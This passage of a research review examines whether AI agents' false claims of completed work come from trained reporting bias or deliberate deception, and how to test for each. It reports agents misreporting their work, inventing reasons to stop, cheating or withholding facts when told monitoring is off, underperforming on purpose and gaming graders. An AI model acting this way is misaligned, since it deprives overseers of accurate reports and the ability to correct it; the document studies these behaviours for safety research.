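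Anthropic's classifier could in principle catch underclaims as well as overclaims, since a report can contradict the log in either direction, but the published rate doesn't separate them. The AppWorld runs that Advani studied are still the best comparison of the two rates in working agents, and apparently every false report in those runs favored the agent.

### Causes other than reward

None of these studies compared models trained with and without a biased grader, so they can't show that reward caused the false reports. Several other causes could produce one-sided errors without any strategy.

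One possible explanation is imitation. People usually summarize a review after finishing it, so most such summaries in a model's training text probably describe complete reviews. A model asked to describe the scope of its own review may imitate them and say that it was complete. This would help explain why agents claimed full coverage about as often after reading very little as after reading almost everything.

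But imitation alone doesn't easily explain the differences between models, which presumably learned from much of the same public text. Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in 10% of its incomplete runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 74%. Later training probably explains some of that gap, though the two models also ran in different agent software. Guo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents fall back on this habit when a tool fails. If graders reinforced the habit, it would be a form of trained reporting bias, not a competing explanation.

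Guo and colleagues also point out that an agent often sees a tool failure only as a short line of text, with no instruction on what to do next. The agent may then treat the error as minor and carry on. The low error rates on Zhu and colleagues' neutral requests fit this explanation, because the model had almost nothing to report there except the failure. The explanation fits the Xarelto case less well, because the agent had recorded that it found no dose.

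An agent may also do only a shallow check and sincerely believe it was thorough. It might search a folder for suspicious terms, find nothing and conclude that it has reviewed every file. On a long job, earlier parts of the log may no longer be in the model's input, so the agent would have to guess what it had read. Smyth and colleagues made sure that each set of files would fit in the input of the eight proprietary models, but they can't rule out this problem for the four open ones. An agent that assumes by default that it finished will make mistakes in its own favor, even though it has no preference for good news.

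The proof review is an example of another cause, in which the model recognizes a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof, and its report restated the faulty step correctly, with the condition the standard argument requires instead of the weaker one in the file. The restated proof was valid, so the model had no error to report.

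In the same reports, the model said that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. Yet the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, which a reader could notice without knowing any mathematics. The model seems to have described the proof it expected. Smyth and colleagues present this as an interpretation, since the model might instead have noticed the fault and failed to mention it in the report.

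Recognition would produce one-sided errors wherever the familiar version of something is the correct one. A reviewer who mentally repairs faulty proofs will approve too many of them, but will rarely find a fault in a sound one. This could explain why a model wrongly says a proof is valid, and perhaps why it sincerely believes it checked the proof. It doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading 239 proofs that it had never opened.

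## When does a trained bias count as deception?

A trained reporting bias counts as deception under definitions based on effects, but not under definitions that require an intention to mislead. Much of the dispute is about the word, but there are also underlying factual questions about the agent, whose answers don't depend on the definition.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who calls the password-reset report deceptive could mean that it gave the developer a false belief, that the agent represented the truth when it wrote the report, or that the agent wrote it because of what the developer would then believe. The agent represents the truth if its internal state carries the information that three tests failed in a form that could affect what it writes, even if it has nothing like a human belief.

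Some variations on the run show that the answers can differ. In all of them, the agent reports that the feature is finished and working when it is broken.

| What happened | Did the developer form a false belief? | Did the agent represent the truth? | Did the agent make the claim to produce that belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the log | Yes | No | No |
| The agent registered the failures but ended with its usual claim of success | Yes | Yes | No |
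| The agent registered the failures and claimed success so that the developer would accept the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent did the same, but the developer had already read the log | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent never ran the tests and claimed success so that the developer would accept the work | Yes | No | Yes |

A trained reporting bias excludes any aim of misleading the developer, but it leaves open whether the agent represented the failures.

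### Definitions based on effects

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, only that the false beliefs it causes are systematically related to some outcome involved in how it was trained or how it works. The paper's examples include Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, which explained a ten-minute outage by telling another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Other examples are chatbots that agree with users' mistakes and models that repeat common misconceptions because they imitate human text.

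A trained reporting bias easily meets this definition, while a single misread log does not. Park and colleagues defend the breadth of their definition on grounds of risk. They argue that what matters for safety is whether people would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a human. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that the definition may be useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining behavior, because it puts a model that repeats a popular error in the same class as one that picks a falsehood for its effect on the reader.

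*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a narrower definition based on effects. It counts an output as deceptive only if the truth was available to the model, in its training data or its input, and misleading the reader helps to carry out the model's instructions. The password-reset agent had the truth in its log, but its instructions were to add a feature, and a false report doesn't help to add it. The definition could exclude that report, although it would cover a similar report from an agent told to close as many support tickets as possible.

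Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, set intention aside too. They call a signal deceptive if it leads a reader to a belief that differs from the system's own, the reader acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. A system that misread its log and reported the error as fact would not meet this definition, because the reader's belief would match its own. Applying the definition therefore still requires knowing what the system represented internally.

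The survey also separates deception from errors that happen to help the system. To count as deception, a false signal must recur in similar situations, become more likely as its benefit to the system grows, and change what readers believe and do. A trained reporting bias fits this description during training, when false claims become more common because they earn more reward. It may not fit afterwards, because a fixed habit would produce the same claim even when the system had nothing to gain.

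### Definitions that require intention

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which a model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates information to create or maintain a belief it considers false. A trained reporting bias can't meet this definition because it isn't deliberate.

Shkolnikov gives the example of a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and conceals the trade, but the user's beliefs have no influence on the result. Weighting the coins would make concealment more common without adding any intention. A trained bias is much like a weighted coin, though under some accounts of deception it matters how the coin came to be weighted.

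Intention is hard to identify from behavior. According to Shkolnikov, the study behind the psychological definition tested models on whether one person could contact another under a set of rules. The researchers treated errors that leaned in one direction as evidence of a hidden preference or intention, and the model's later answer to an easier question as evidence of what it had believed. Shkolnikov objects that the lean could come from limits on the model's ability, and that nobody showed how misleading the user would benefit the model. When applied to an agent's reports about its own work, this method could also classify a trained bias as deliberate deception, because training with a biased grader pushes errors in one direction without any intention.

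Philosophers also disagree about whether a deceiver has to disbelieve the claim, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes. Lying is usually defined more narrowly than deception. According to an early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most common definition of lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The entry concludes that nobody can lie by omission. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported compiling every module but left out that it had never opened some of them. It wasn't lying by this definition, but it could still have been deceiving the user.

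### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) describes speakers who are neither honest nor lying. A liar has to think they know the truth in order to say something else, while a bullshitter ignores the facts unless they affect "his interest in getting away with what he says." This exception means that Frankfurt's bullshitter has a purpose, as does the agent in the table that never ran the tests, whereas a trained bias might have none.

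In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) drops the requirement of a purpose and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter." DeVilling argues that if a reward depends on how an answer strikes raters and not on whether it is true, the whole system is indifferent to truth and its confident inventions are not deception. This describes a grader that does not use the record, but it is too strong for preference training in general, since ordinary PPO improved accuracy in most of Leng and colleagues' comparisons.

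Liang and colleagues turned indifference into a number, the Bullshit Index. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a statement when asked a multiple-choice question, and let y be 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the opposite. With r as the correlation between the two,

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its estimated beliefs and near 1 if the claims are unrelated to those beliefs. In the simulated shop, preference training for user satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. The association between what the assistant had learned about a product and what it told the customer also weakened, from 0.58 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

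The index can't distinguish a trained bias from self-serving lies. Suppose an agent always represents the outcome of its runs correctly and half of them succeed. If it misreports 10% of its failures and 10% of its successes, its index is 0.20. If training changes these rates to 45% and 1.5%, as in the earlier worked example, the index rises to 0.41. A strategic agent with the same error rates would get the same index. Liang and colleagues treat a correlation near −1 as the sign of lying, but an agent would have to misreport most of its successes as well as its failures to get one. An agent that lied in 90% of its failed runs and told the truth about every success would have an index of 0.77, which would suggest indifference to the truth.

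Another of the study's results fits indifference to truth less well. Before preference training, a true but misleading statement reduced the customer's benefit by an estimated 0.49 points on the study's measure, other things equal. After training, the estimated reduction was 0.89 points. Picking true facts that mislead seems to require some attention to the facts. But selection could also produce this pattern if raters catch false statements more often than they notice omissions.

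### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, in the essay from Redwood Research, calls the behavior "apparent-success-seeking." The agent acts as though it were trying to look successful, sometimes doing the task less well as a result. Greenblatt attributes most of this to learned heuristics, motivated reasoning and invented justifications rather than a coherent plan. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest for behaving the same way.

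Some of the cases come close to lying. An agent ran a script to set up new machines, and the script printed errors showing that it had failed. The agent said the task was done without mentioning the errors. In another case, Greenblatt's software allowed an agent to stop only after it had written a sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. Agents were instructed to write the sentence only if it was true, but they sometimes wrote it when it was false. Greenblatt calls such a statement clearly a lie. However, because writing the sentence ended the run, an agent could have written it just to stop, without regard to what anyone would believe.

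Agents also invented reasons to stop, such as time limits that didn't exist. When Greenblatt questioned one, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse. Greenblatt gives this confession little weight and considers it about as informative as asking another AI to read the transcript and explain what happened.

With less confidence, Greenblatt reports that agents seem reluctant to run tests that might expose faults in their own work. They would rather run narrow tests that are likely to pass than test the whole system. If training caused this reluctance, then training biased what agents find out as well as what they report. An agent could then truthfully say it knows of no problems, because it avoided looking for them. Asking whether the agent represented the truth would miss this bias, which acted earlier, when the agent chose its tests.

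### What does an admission show?

Greenblatt suggests an agent that admits to unfinished work as soon as the user asks "might know at some level" that the work was incomplete, which would mean it withheld the information. Alternatively, the question may have prompted a check the agent had not made before.

One of Greenblatt's cases supports the idea that the agent already had the information. Greenblatt asked a model to merge several solutions to a task and describe how they differed. One solution was blatantly cheating. The model didn't point this out in its description, but it did so immediately when asked. The description had enough detail for a careful reader to work out that the solution cheated, so the model had at least given the underlying facts before anyone asked. It may not have classified them as cheating until then.

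Shkolnikov explains that a later answer can't settle the matter because asking a question adds text to the model's input, which changes its internal state before it answers. In one experiment, Shkolnikov told two open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could have contained its own secret choice, and the models named one only because they were asked.

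But an agent that admits to skipping work is in a somewhat different position. In the choosing game, nothing in the input determined the answer, whereas the password-reset log recorded three failures before the agent wrote its report. When Shkolnikov put a secret choice in the input and asked the models for it, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Models can therefore retrieve a recorded fact very reliably when a question calls for it. We don't know whether the agent used the record of those failures when it wrote its report, before anyone had questioned it.

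The wording of the question matters too. "Did you complete the full instructions?" suggests that the user has doubts, and Greenblatt found that asking an agent to look for issues can lead it to assume there is one. DeVilling describes a model that states the exact time in Tokyo, then apologizes when the user points out that it has no access to the current time. The user had supplied the answer, so the apology reveals little about what the model had represented. An admission is more informative if it includes details the user didn't mention, and if the agent doesn't make similar admissions after runs it did complete.

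Even reliable evidence that the agent knew about the failures would not show why it wrote what it did. It might have noticed them and still written its usual ending. A quick admission also doesn't rule out that the agent was trying to win approval. A denial is more likely to fail once a user asks directly, so an agent seeking approval might do best to confess.

### "No strategy, so no deception"

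The argument that agents with a trained bias don't deceive can be written with three premises:

1. A biased grader can produce self-favoring errors without any strategy.
2. The false reports in question came about in this way.
3. Deception requires a strategy.

The claim that a biased grader can cause self-favoring errors is well supported. It follows from the mathematics of preference training, and small experiments have produced false claims by rewarding them.

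It is much less certain that a trained bias explains a particular agent's reports. Greenblatt's impression of a jumble of heuristics fits that explanation, but the reward-seeking experiments on o3 are evidence against pure habit in at least that model.

Deception requires a strategy under definitions based on intention, but not under Park and colleagues' definition. Lang and colleagues' "deceptive inflation" doesn't require intention either. The word "strategy" is also ambiguous. It can mean a coherent plan, which Greenblatt doubts that agents have, but a speaker can deceive without one. A child who blurts out "It wasn't me" has no plan, but says it because of what a parent will believe.

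Shkolnikov found a similar sensitivity to the reader. The same two models played an automated trader that had acted on an inside tip and then had to say whether it had received non-public information. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen, although the denial brought no financial gain. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

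The models could have learned this pattern from stories in which people hide what others don't yet know, so it doesn't show that they had a goal of their own. Even so, the pattern shows that a reader's knowledge can influence a false answer without any long-term plan. An agent can therefore lack a strategy in Greenblatt's sense and still give reports that depend on what they will lead someone to believe.

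### A bias that pays because it misleads

The strongest case for calling a trained bias deceptive comes from biology. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The firefly presumably doesn't know what the male believes, but biologists still call the signal deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that deceptive states have the function of causing misinformation. On a common view, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to keep it. Selection kept the false flashes because they mislead males, so misleading males is their function.

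Preference training can select a false report in the same way. The 69 of 100 people who chose the false password-reset report presumably did so because they believed it. A reward model trained on their choices would score similar reports higher, and the policy would learn to write them. The policy would then write misleading reports because earlier ones had misled people, though it might have no representation of that effect.

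This argument doesn't cover every trained bias. If a grader can see the log and still scores good news higher, false reports earn reward without misleading the grader, and any effect on later readers is a side effect. If a model completed every training task, "done" earned reward because it was true, and a false "done" on a harder task is a failure of generalization. Feng and colleagues used a reward that didn't depend on what models said about their puzzles, so false claims of success had no function. Two agents trained differently could therefore write identical reports, with only one being deceptive in function. Philosophers also dispute the functional theory. *Deception as Mimicry* defends and refines it in response to objections by Birch and by Fallis and Lewis.

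Even if a bias is deceptive in function, one could argue that blame and remedy depend on the mechanism. If false reports come from a habit that a faulty grader reinforced, the responsibility lies mainly with the developers who chose the grader. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration for hallucinations, but adversarial tests, causal analysis and governance for deception. A trained bias fits neither category neatly, because it may meet their criteria for deception, but the obvious remedy is a grader that doesn't reward false claims.

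That repair might not work on an agent that considers what its grader can see, since the agent could learn to be honest only where someone checks. Greenblatt also worries that a habit could develop into something more strategic. Poor grading rewards cheating in training, while developers prefer to release models that behave well in use. Together, these pressures favor models that cheat in training and hide the tendency afterwards, including models that behave well only to gain power later.

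## Which tests separate a trained bias from deliberate misrepresentation?

The best tests change something that should affect deliberate misrepresentation but not a trained bias, such as whether the model appears to have a stake in the answer or what it believes about its grader. Tests of what the model knows are weaker, because a model can have the truth available and still misreport it out of habit. The table shows how each explanation predicts an overclaiming model will behave when only one thing changes.

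| What changes | Unbiased mistakes | Trained reporting bias | Reward-seeking | Deliberate misrepresentation for a further end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking weak now serves the model's apparent interest | Still no lean | Still leans toward "done" | Still leans toward "done" if the model thinks its grader rewards that | Leans toward "not done" |
| The model comes to believe its grader rewards candor | No change | No change | False success claims mostly stop | They stop only if approval helps the further end |
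| An unfamiliar cue shows that checks are likely | No change | No change | They fall if the model expects to lose reward when caught | They fall if getting caught would defeat the end |
| The question has new wording but the same meaning | No steady lean | May change a lot if the habit depends on wording | Little change unless the wording hints at what the grader wants | Little change if the reader would believe the same thing |
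| A corrected grader replaces the biased one in training | Little change | The lean shrinks | Reports follow the new grader | False claims may survive where nobody checks |

The cue in the third row has to be unfamiliar because training can teach a model a habitual response to familiar cues, as may have happened in Advani's telecom runs.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, but then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests a conditioned response rather than an attempt to influence what the owner believes.

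The wording row is the least useful for telling the explanations apart. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* asked its questions in both original and reversed forms, which helps to rule out a simple preference for one answer. It found that each model kept leaning the same way as the questions got harder, with o3-mini tending to conceal and the others to fabricate. A fixed habit would be at least as consistent, so this result doesn't favor deliberate misrepresentation.

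### Reversing the model's apparent interest

Suppose an agent attempts tasks whose outcome a program records, then reports "done" or "not done". In half of the runs, it has reason to believe that models that look capable will stay in use, and in the other half, that they will be withdrawn. Its beliefs about what its grader rewards are the same throughout. Each run also succeeds or fails, so the design has four cells. Each cell has one possible error, which is reporting "done" after a failure or "not done" after a success.

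All the rates below are invented. False success is a share of failed runs, and false failure is a share of successful ones.

| Explanation | False success, looking capable helps | False failure, looking capable helps | False success, looking weak helps | False failure, looking weak helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased mistakes | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Trained reporting bias | 45% | 1.5% | 45% | 1.5% |
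| Strategy that follows the model's interest | 45% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 45% |
| Habit in half the runs, strategy in the other half | 45% | 1.5% | 23% | 23% |

When looking capable helps the model, the last three rows are identical. Ordinary agent tests resemble this condition, so even a very large excess of false success claims wouldn't reveal a strategy. When looking weak helps, a model with the habit still falsely claims success, even though this now works against it, while a model with the strategy falsely claims failure instead.

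The mixed agent shows why researchers need both halves. In the second half alone, it looks like an agent with no bias that simply makes a lot of mistakes. To separate the two influences, researchers can calculate the agent's lean toward "done" in each half:

$$\ell=\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{logit}P(\text{done}\mid\text{success})+\operatorname{logit}P(\text{done}\mid\text{failure})\Big]$$

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The lean is zero if the two error rates are equal and positive if the agent favors "done". It can then be split into a part that stays and a part that reverses:

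$$h=\frac{\ell_{\text{capable}}+\ell_{\text{weak}}}{2},\qquad k=\frac{\ell_{\text{capable}}-\ell_{\text{weak}}}{2}$$

The pure habit has h = 2 and k = 0, the pure strategy has h = 0 and k = 2, and the mixed agent has 1 for both.

A real result could easily fall in between. If false success dropped from 45% to 23% and false failure rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, the lean would fall from 2 to 1, giving h = 1.5 and k = 0.5. This result could come from a habit that the model's interest weakens slightly, a strategy that operates in a minority of runs, or a full strategy in an agent that only half believed what it had learned. Averages can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would have to check whether the reports reversed completely on some kinds of task and not at all on others.

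Testers would also have to check that the agent had not just become less accurate. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) distinguishes a change in ability from a change in the threshold for giving an answer, which reduces one kind of error but increases another. Reversing the agent's interest should cause such a trade-off, with false reports of success falling as false reports of failure rise. If both rise, the agent may be confused.

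Researchers need many runs to detect a small effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false success from 45% to 40%, they would need about 1,500 failed runs in each half.

### Two experiments that come close

*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) reversed the direction of an incentive given to small open models that read images. The model reported the position of a red circle on a numbered line to a client, who would move to exactly that position. According to its prompt, the model would receive the highest simulated payment if the client ended up at the circle or, in other runs, a few units to one side of it. In those other runs, the paid side was the left in half of the scenes and the right in the other half.

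When the prompt also stated the circle's true position in words, two Qwen models shifted their reports by exactly the amount the incentive rewarded in all 120 scenes. Their errors fully reversed when the incentive did, which a fixed bias toward one side can't explain. But the prompt had spelled out the incentive, so the models may have treated it as an instruction. Even when the prompt said that the client wanted the truth, three of the study's four models still misreported every position given in words. Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent.

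The smaller Qwen model's results also show why tests need to reward errors in both directions, since testing only one would have given a misleading picture of how strongly the reward affected the model. When it had to read the position from the image, it answered truthfully in 18 of 60 scenes where erring left earned a reward, but in only 2 of 60 where erring right did.

The study's controls would also be useful in tests of agents. One was a neutral question about the circle's position, to check that the model could read the scene. Another replaced the payment with a plain instruction to shift the answer, to check that the model could do the arithmetic. An agent that can't recognize success, or won't write "not done" even on request, could fail to reverse its reports for reasons unrelated to habit.

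Shkolnikov's trading experiment comes closer to testing motive. The model played a trader with the objective of maximizing returns, and denying the inside tip either protected the gains or forfeited them. If the models were serving that objective, the objective should have made denial more likely when it protected the gains and less likely when it forfeited them. Under positively worded questions, the objective raised Gemma's preference for denial by 12 percentage points when denial protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points, respectively.

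The effect therefore shrank when denial reduced the payoff, but it did not reverse. Splitting the effect in the same way as the lean gives a fixed part of 7.5 points and a reversing part of 4.5 for Gemma, and 6.5 and 2.5 for Qwen. A profit-minded role may simply call up stories about traders who deny things. But Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because, in the conditions it relies on, the models fell below standard on checks of whether they had taken in the payoff. A model that missed the change in payoff would look as if it were denying out of habit.

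### Do models ever underreport their ability?

Testing for reversed reports is worthwhile only if models sometimes make themselves look weak. Several studies have found that models score lower on tests when led to expect bad consequences from a high score. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues in a prompt can cause this without any training to deceive.

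These findings show that models can underperform selectively, but they are weaker evidence that models choose to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review, describes prominent cases in which the prompt supplied the goal or even an instruction to answer wrongly. Doing badly on a test also differs from finishing a task and then reporting failure, the error that matters in the reversed-interest design.

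Deliberate underperformance can also look like a habit to someone who sees only the answers. Neuropsychologists use two-choice questions to test people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half right, so someone who scores well below half must know the answers and be avoiding them. But according to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform mostly favored answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the right ones.

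*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* found the opposite mismatch in coding tasks, where some models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. An intention stated in a model's private reasoning is strong evidence of strategy when the model acts on it, so researchers have to check whether it did.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

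The clearest evidence against a pure habit is still an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, who used invented documents to change what versions of o3 believed about their grader. They didn't rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how models responded, so they gave o3 no behavior to copy.

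A single change of belief would have been hard to interpret. A model that learns its grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party and trained two copies of the model on opposite sets of documents. If G is the grader, D the other party and f a behavior, their measure is

$$\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants }f,\;D\text{ wants not-}f)-\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants not-}f,\;D\text{ wants }f)$$

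A model that ignores both parties scores zero. A positive score means that it tends to side with its grader.

In the promise-breaking test, swapping the beliefs changed the rate of broken promises by 16 points in the early version (40% against 24%) and 78 points in the late one (87% against 9%). This multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 and 68, respectively. Both sets of documents discussed honesty and task completion but differed in who wanted which, so a fixed habit would have produced similar rates in the two copies.

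Before reading any documents, the late version already had a rate close to the 87% it showed after being taught that its grader rewarded completion. Teaching it the other belief made it keep its promises. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

In a second test by Højmark and colleagues, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one late. This test is closer to the password-reset case because the dishonest act is a false report.

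The researchers also ruled out the possibility that later versions had just become more suggestible. They repeated the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, but its choices among the other three changed comparatively little.

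Another check used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the average difference in the grader's favor was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way and 33 points in the original. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points after such training and 2 before. Training on exploitable rewards can therefore increase what the method measures.

The versions of o3 had no safety training and all came from one training run, so the rates may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released or for other models. Most of the tasks were also short. Training on documents could have changed the model in unintended ways, though the mirrored design makes that a less likely cause of the difference between copies.

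### Why sensitivity to the grader does not reveal a further aim

The promise-breaking test can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, because either would break the promise when it thought the grader rewarded completion. Højmark and colleagues don't try to make this distinction.

To test whether a model values approval itself or uses it to protect another objective, researchers could hold fixed the model's belief about what the grader rewards and change only what the score affects. If a high score no longer influenced training or release, a model that valued approval itself should still pursue it, while a model protecting another objective would have no reason to please the grader and should stop. If the model's behavior didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might doubt that the score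 had lost its influence.

Reward-seeking can still involve deliberate misrepresentation. In one transcript, the late version of o3 planned to make a false promise and called the plan explicit deception. It then made the promise and broke it, apparently for the sake of the grade. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

A model that cheats for reward isn't always thinking about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests whenever it meets them. They contrast this with a version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4. Reinforcement alone could have taught the first model to skip tests, but the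 user's request gave o3 no reason to choose an even number.

### Changing the chance of being checked

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, used a similar method to change whether models believed they were being watched. They worked mostly with models prompted to pursue a hidden goal only when confident that they were unobserved. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can expose a strategy already known to be present.

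In one scenario, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant, and a customer asked about the drawbacks of a subscription. A memo said that monitoring was off. The model withheld the drawbacks in only 11% of runs, and it often disclosed them because it suspected a trap. After training on documents that made the memo believable, it withheld them in 90% of runs. The training changed its behavior only a little when the prompt didn't say that monitoring was off.

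A prompt alone would therefore have missed most of the strategy. Someone who saw the 11% figure might have concluded that monitoring barely affected the model, as would also be expected if the behavior were a habit. Haroen and colleagues treat the difference between watched and unwatched runs as a lower bound, and they warn that finding no difference does not rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

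The training can also change behavior whether or not the model is told it is being monitored. In a set of coding tasks, cheating rose from 39% to 100% when the model was told that monitoring was down, but also from 3% to 32% when it was told that monitoring was active. The first increase alone would overstate how much the model was responding to the absence of a monitor, and comparing it with the second removes some of this general effect.

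### Asking the agent afterwards

Quick admissions like those Greenblatt observed are compatible with both a trained bias and deliberate misrepresentation, for the reasons given earlier. Denials are too, because a model with a habit of favorable reporting could also answer questions about its report favorably, and a model that lied deliberately could keep lying when asked.

Smith and colleagues point out that asking a model the same thing in several ways is usually a good way to find out what it believes, but this fails if the model is keeping up a lie, which is the case that matters most.

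Looking for indirect signs of knowledge can help. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to believe that the user was female but deny knowing the user's gender. One of them denied knowing it when asked directly, but used feminine forms for the speaker when asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French.

A similar test for the password-reset agent would give it a second task that depends on the feature, such as writing instructions for users. If the agent avoided the broken feature or built a workaround, it must have carried over some information about the failure. That behavior would be better evidence of knowledge than an admission, because the task doesn't suggest that anything went wrong, but it still wouldn't show why the first report was false.

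### Probes for knowledge of the truth

Probing a model's activations avoids some problems with questioning it, because a probe doesn't rely on the model's answer. But if a probe shows that a model represents the truth just after saying something false, the cause could still be either a trained bias or deliberate misrepresentation. The models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained to bluff still represented the truth, even though training had simply rewarded them for making a claim that wasn't checked.

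A negative probe result is also ambiguous, because the agent may have made an honest mistake or the probe may have failed. Cooney and colleagues measured how often this type of tool fails on models trained to lie. They tested three detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of a model's answers, plus a language model that read the tested model's reasoning. The scores are medians of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

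| Detector | Lies requested in a prompt | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score is partly an artifact, because the researchers kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

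The poor scores matter here because the reporting bias also comes from training, not from an instruction in the prompt. A detector that works well on requested lies may not work on an agent's reports. Cooney and colleagues also doubt whether many existing models trained to say false things are lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a conditioned reflex with no sense that it is false. Unless researchers know whether the model is lying, they can't tell whether a detector that flags nothing has failed or is correct.

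### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each of its 1,500 scenarios gives the model a reason to make a false statement, such as a request for misleading publicity. The researchers then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers were consistent, they treated them as the model's belief, and they counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it differed from that belief.

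This test separates honesty from accuracy. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows the truth and contradicts it, so a model can do well on a factual quiz and still lie. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to be somewhat less honest. In the original tests from March 2025, on models that are now old, the share of scenarios with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

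To apply the same method to an agent, one would compare its final report with its answer to a neutral question such as "How many tests failed?" If the report said "none" and the neutral answer was "three", the error wouldn't be a simple misreading. But a habit that operates only in final reports would explain the mismatch as well as a deliberate lie would. MASK's definition of lying includes an intention to be believed, but Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios and didn't check whether the model had it.

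To support MASK's labels, its researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. The model's answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases, but that figure includes honest statements, so it isn't the share of lies that the model admitted. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which used MASK among other tests, found that models can express more confidence when defending an answer than when estimating the chance that it is true. This comparison also separates what a model believes from what it says, but it doesn't explain the gap, which training that rewards confidence could produce.

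Smith and colleagues raise a different objection, that models may treat the scenarios as fiction. Statements made in a role can contradict a model's beliefs without being meant to deceive anyone. In one scenario, a guard at a secret facility must tell the president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and unwavering eyes. When the researchers asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often named an AI researcher.

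### Retraining with a corrected grader

If false reports become rarer after developers correct a biased grader, that does not establish that the reports were a trained habit, because a reward-seeking model would also become more honest once it had learned what the new grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward, leaving it as willing as before to follow the grader.

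False reports that persist after retraining don't identify the cause. A strategic model might still make them where it expects no check. A trained bias might survive on tasks the retraining left out. This may have happened when OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks and its later models still overstated their reviews. The retraining could also have moved the bias to another trait.

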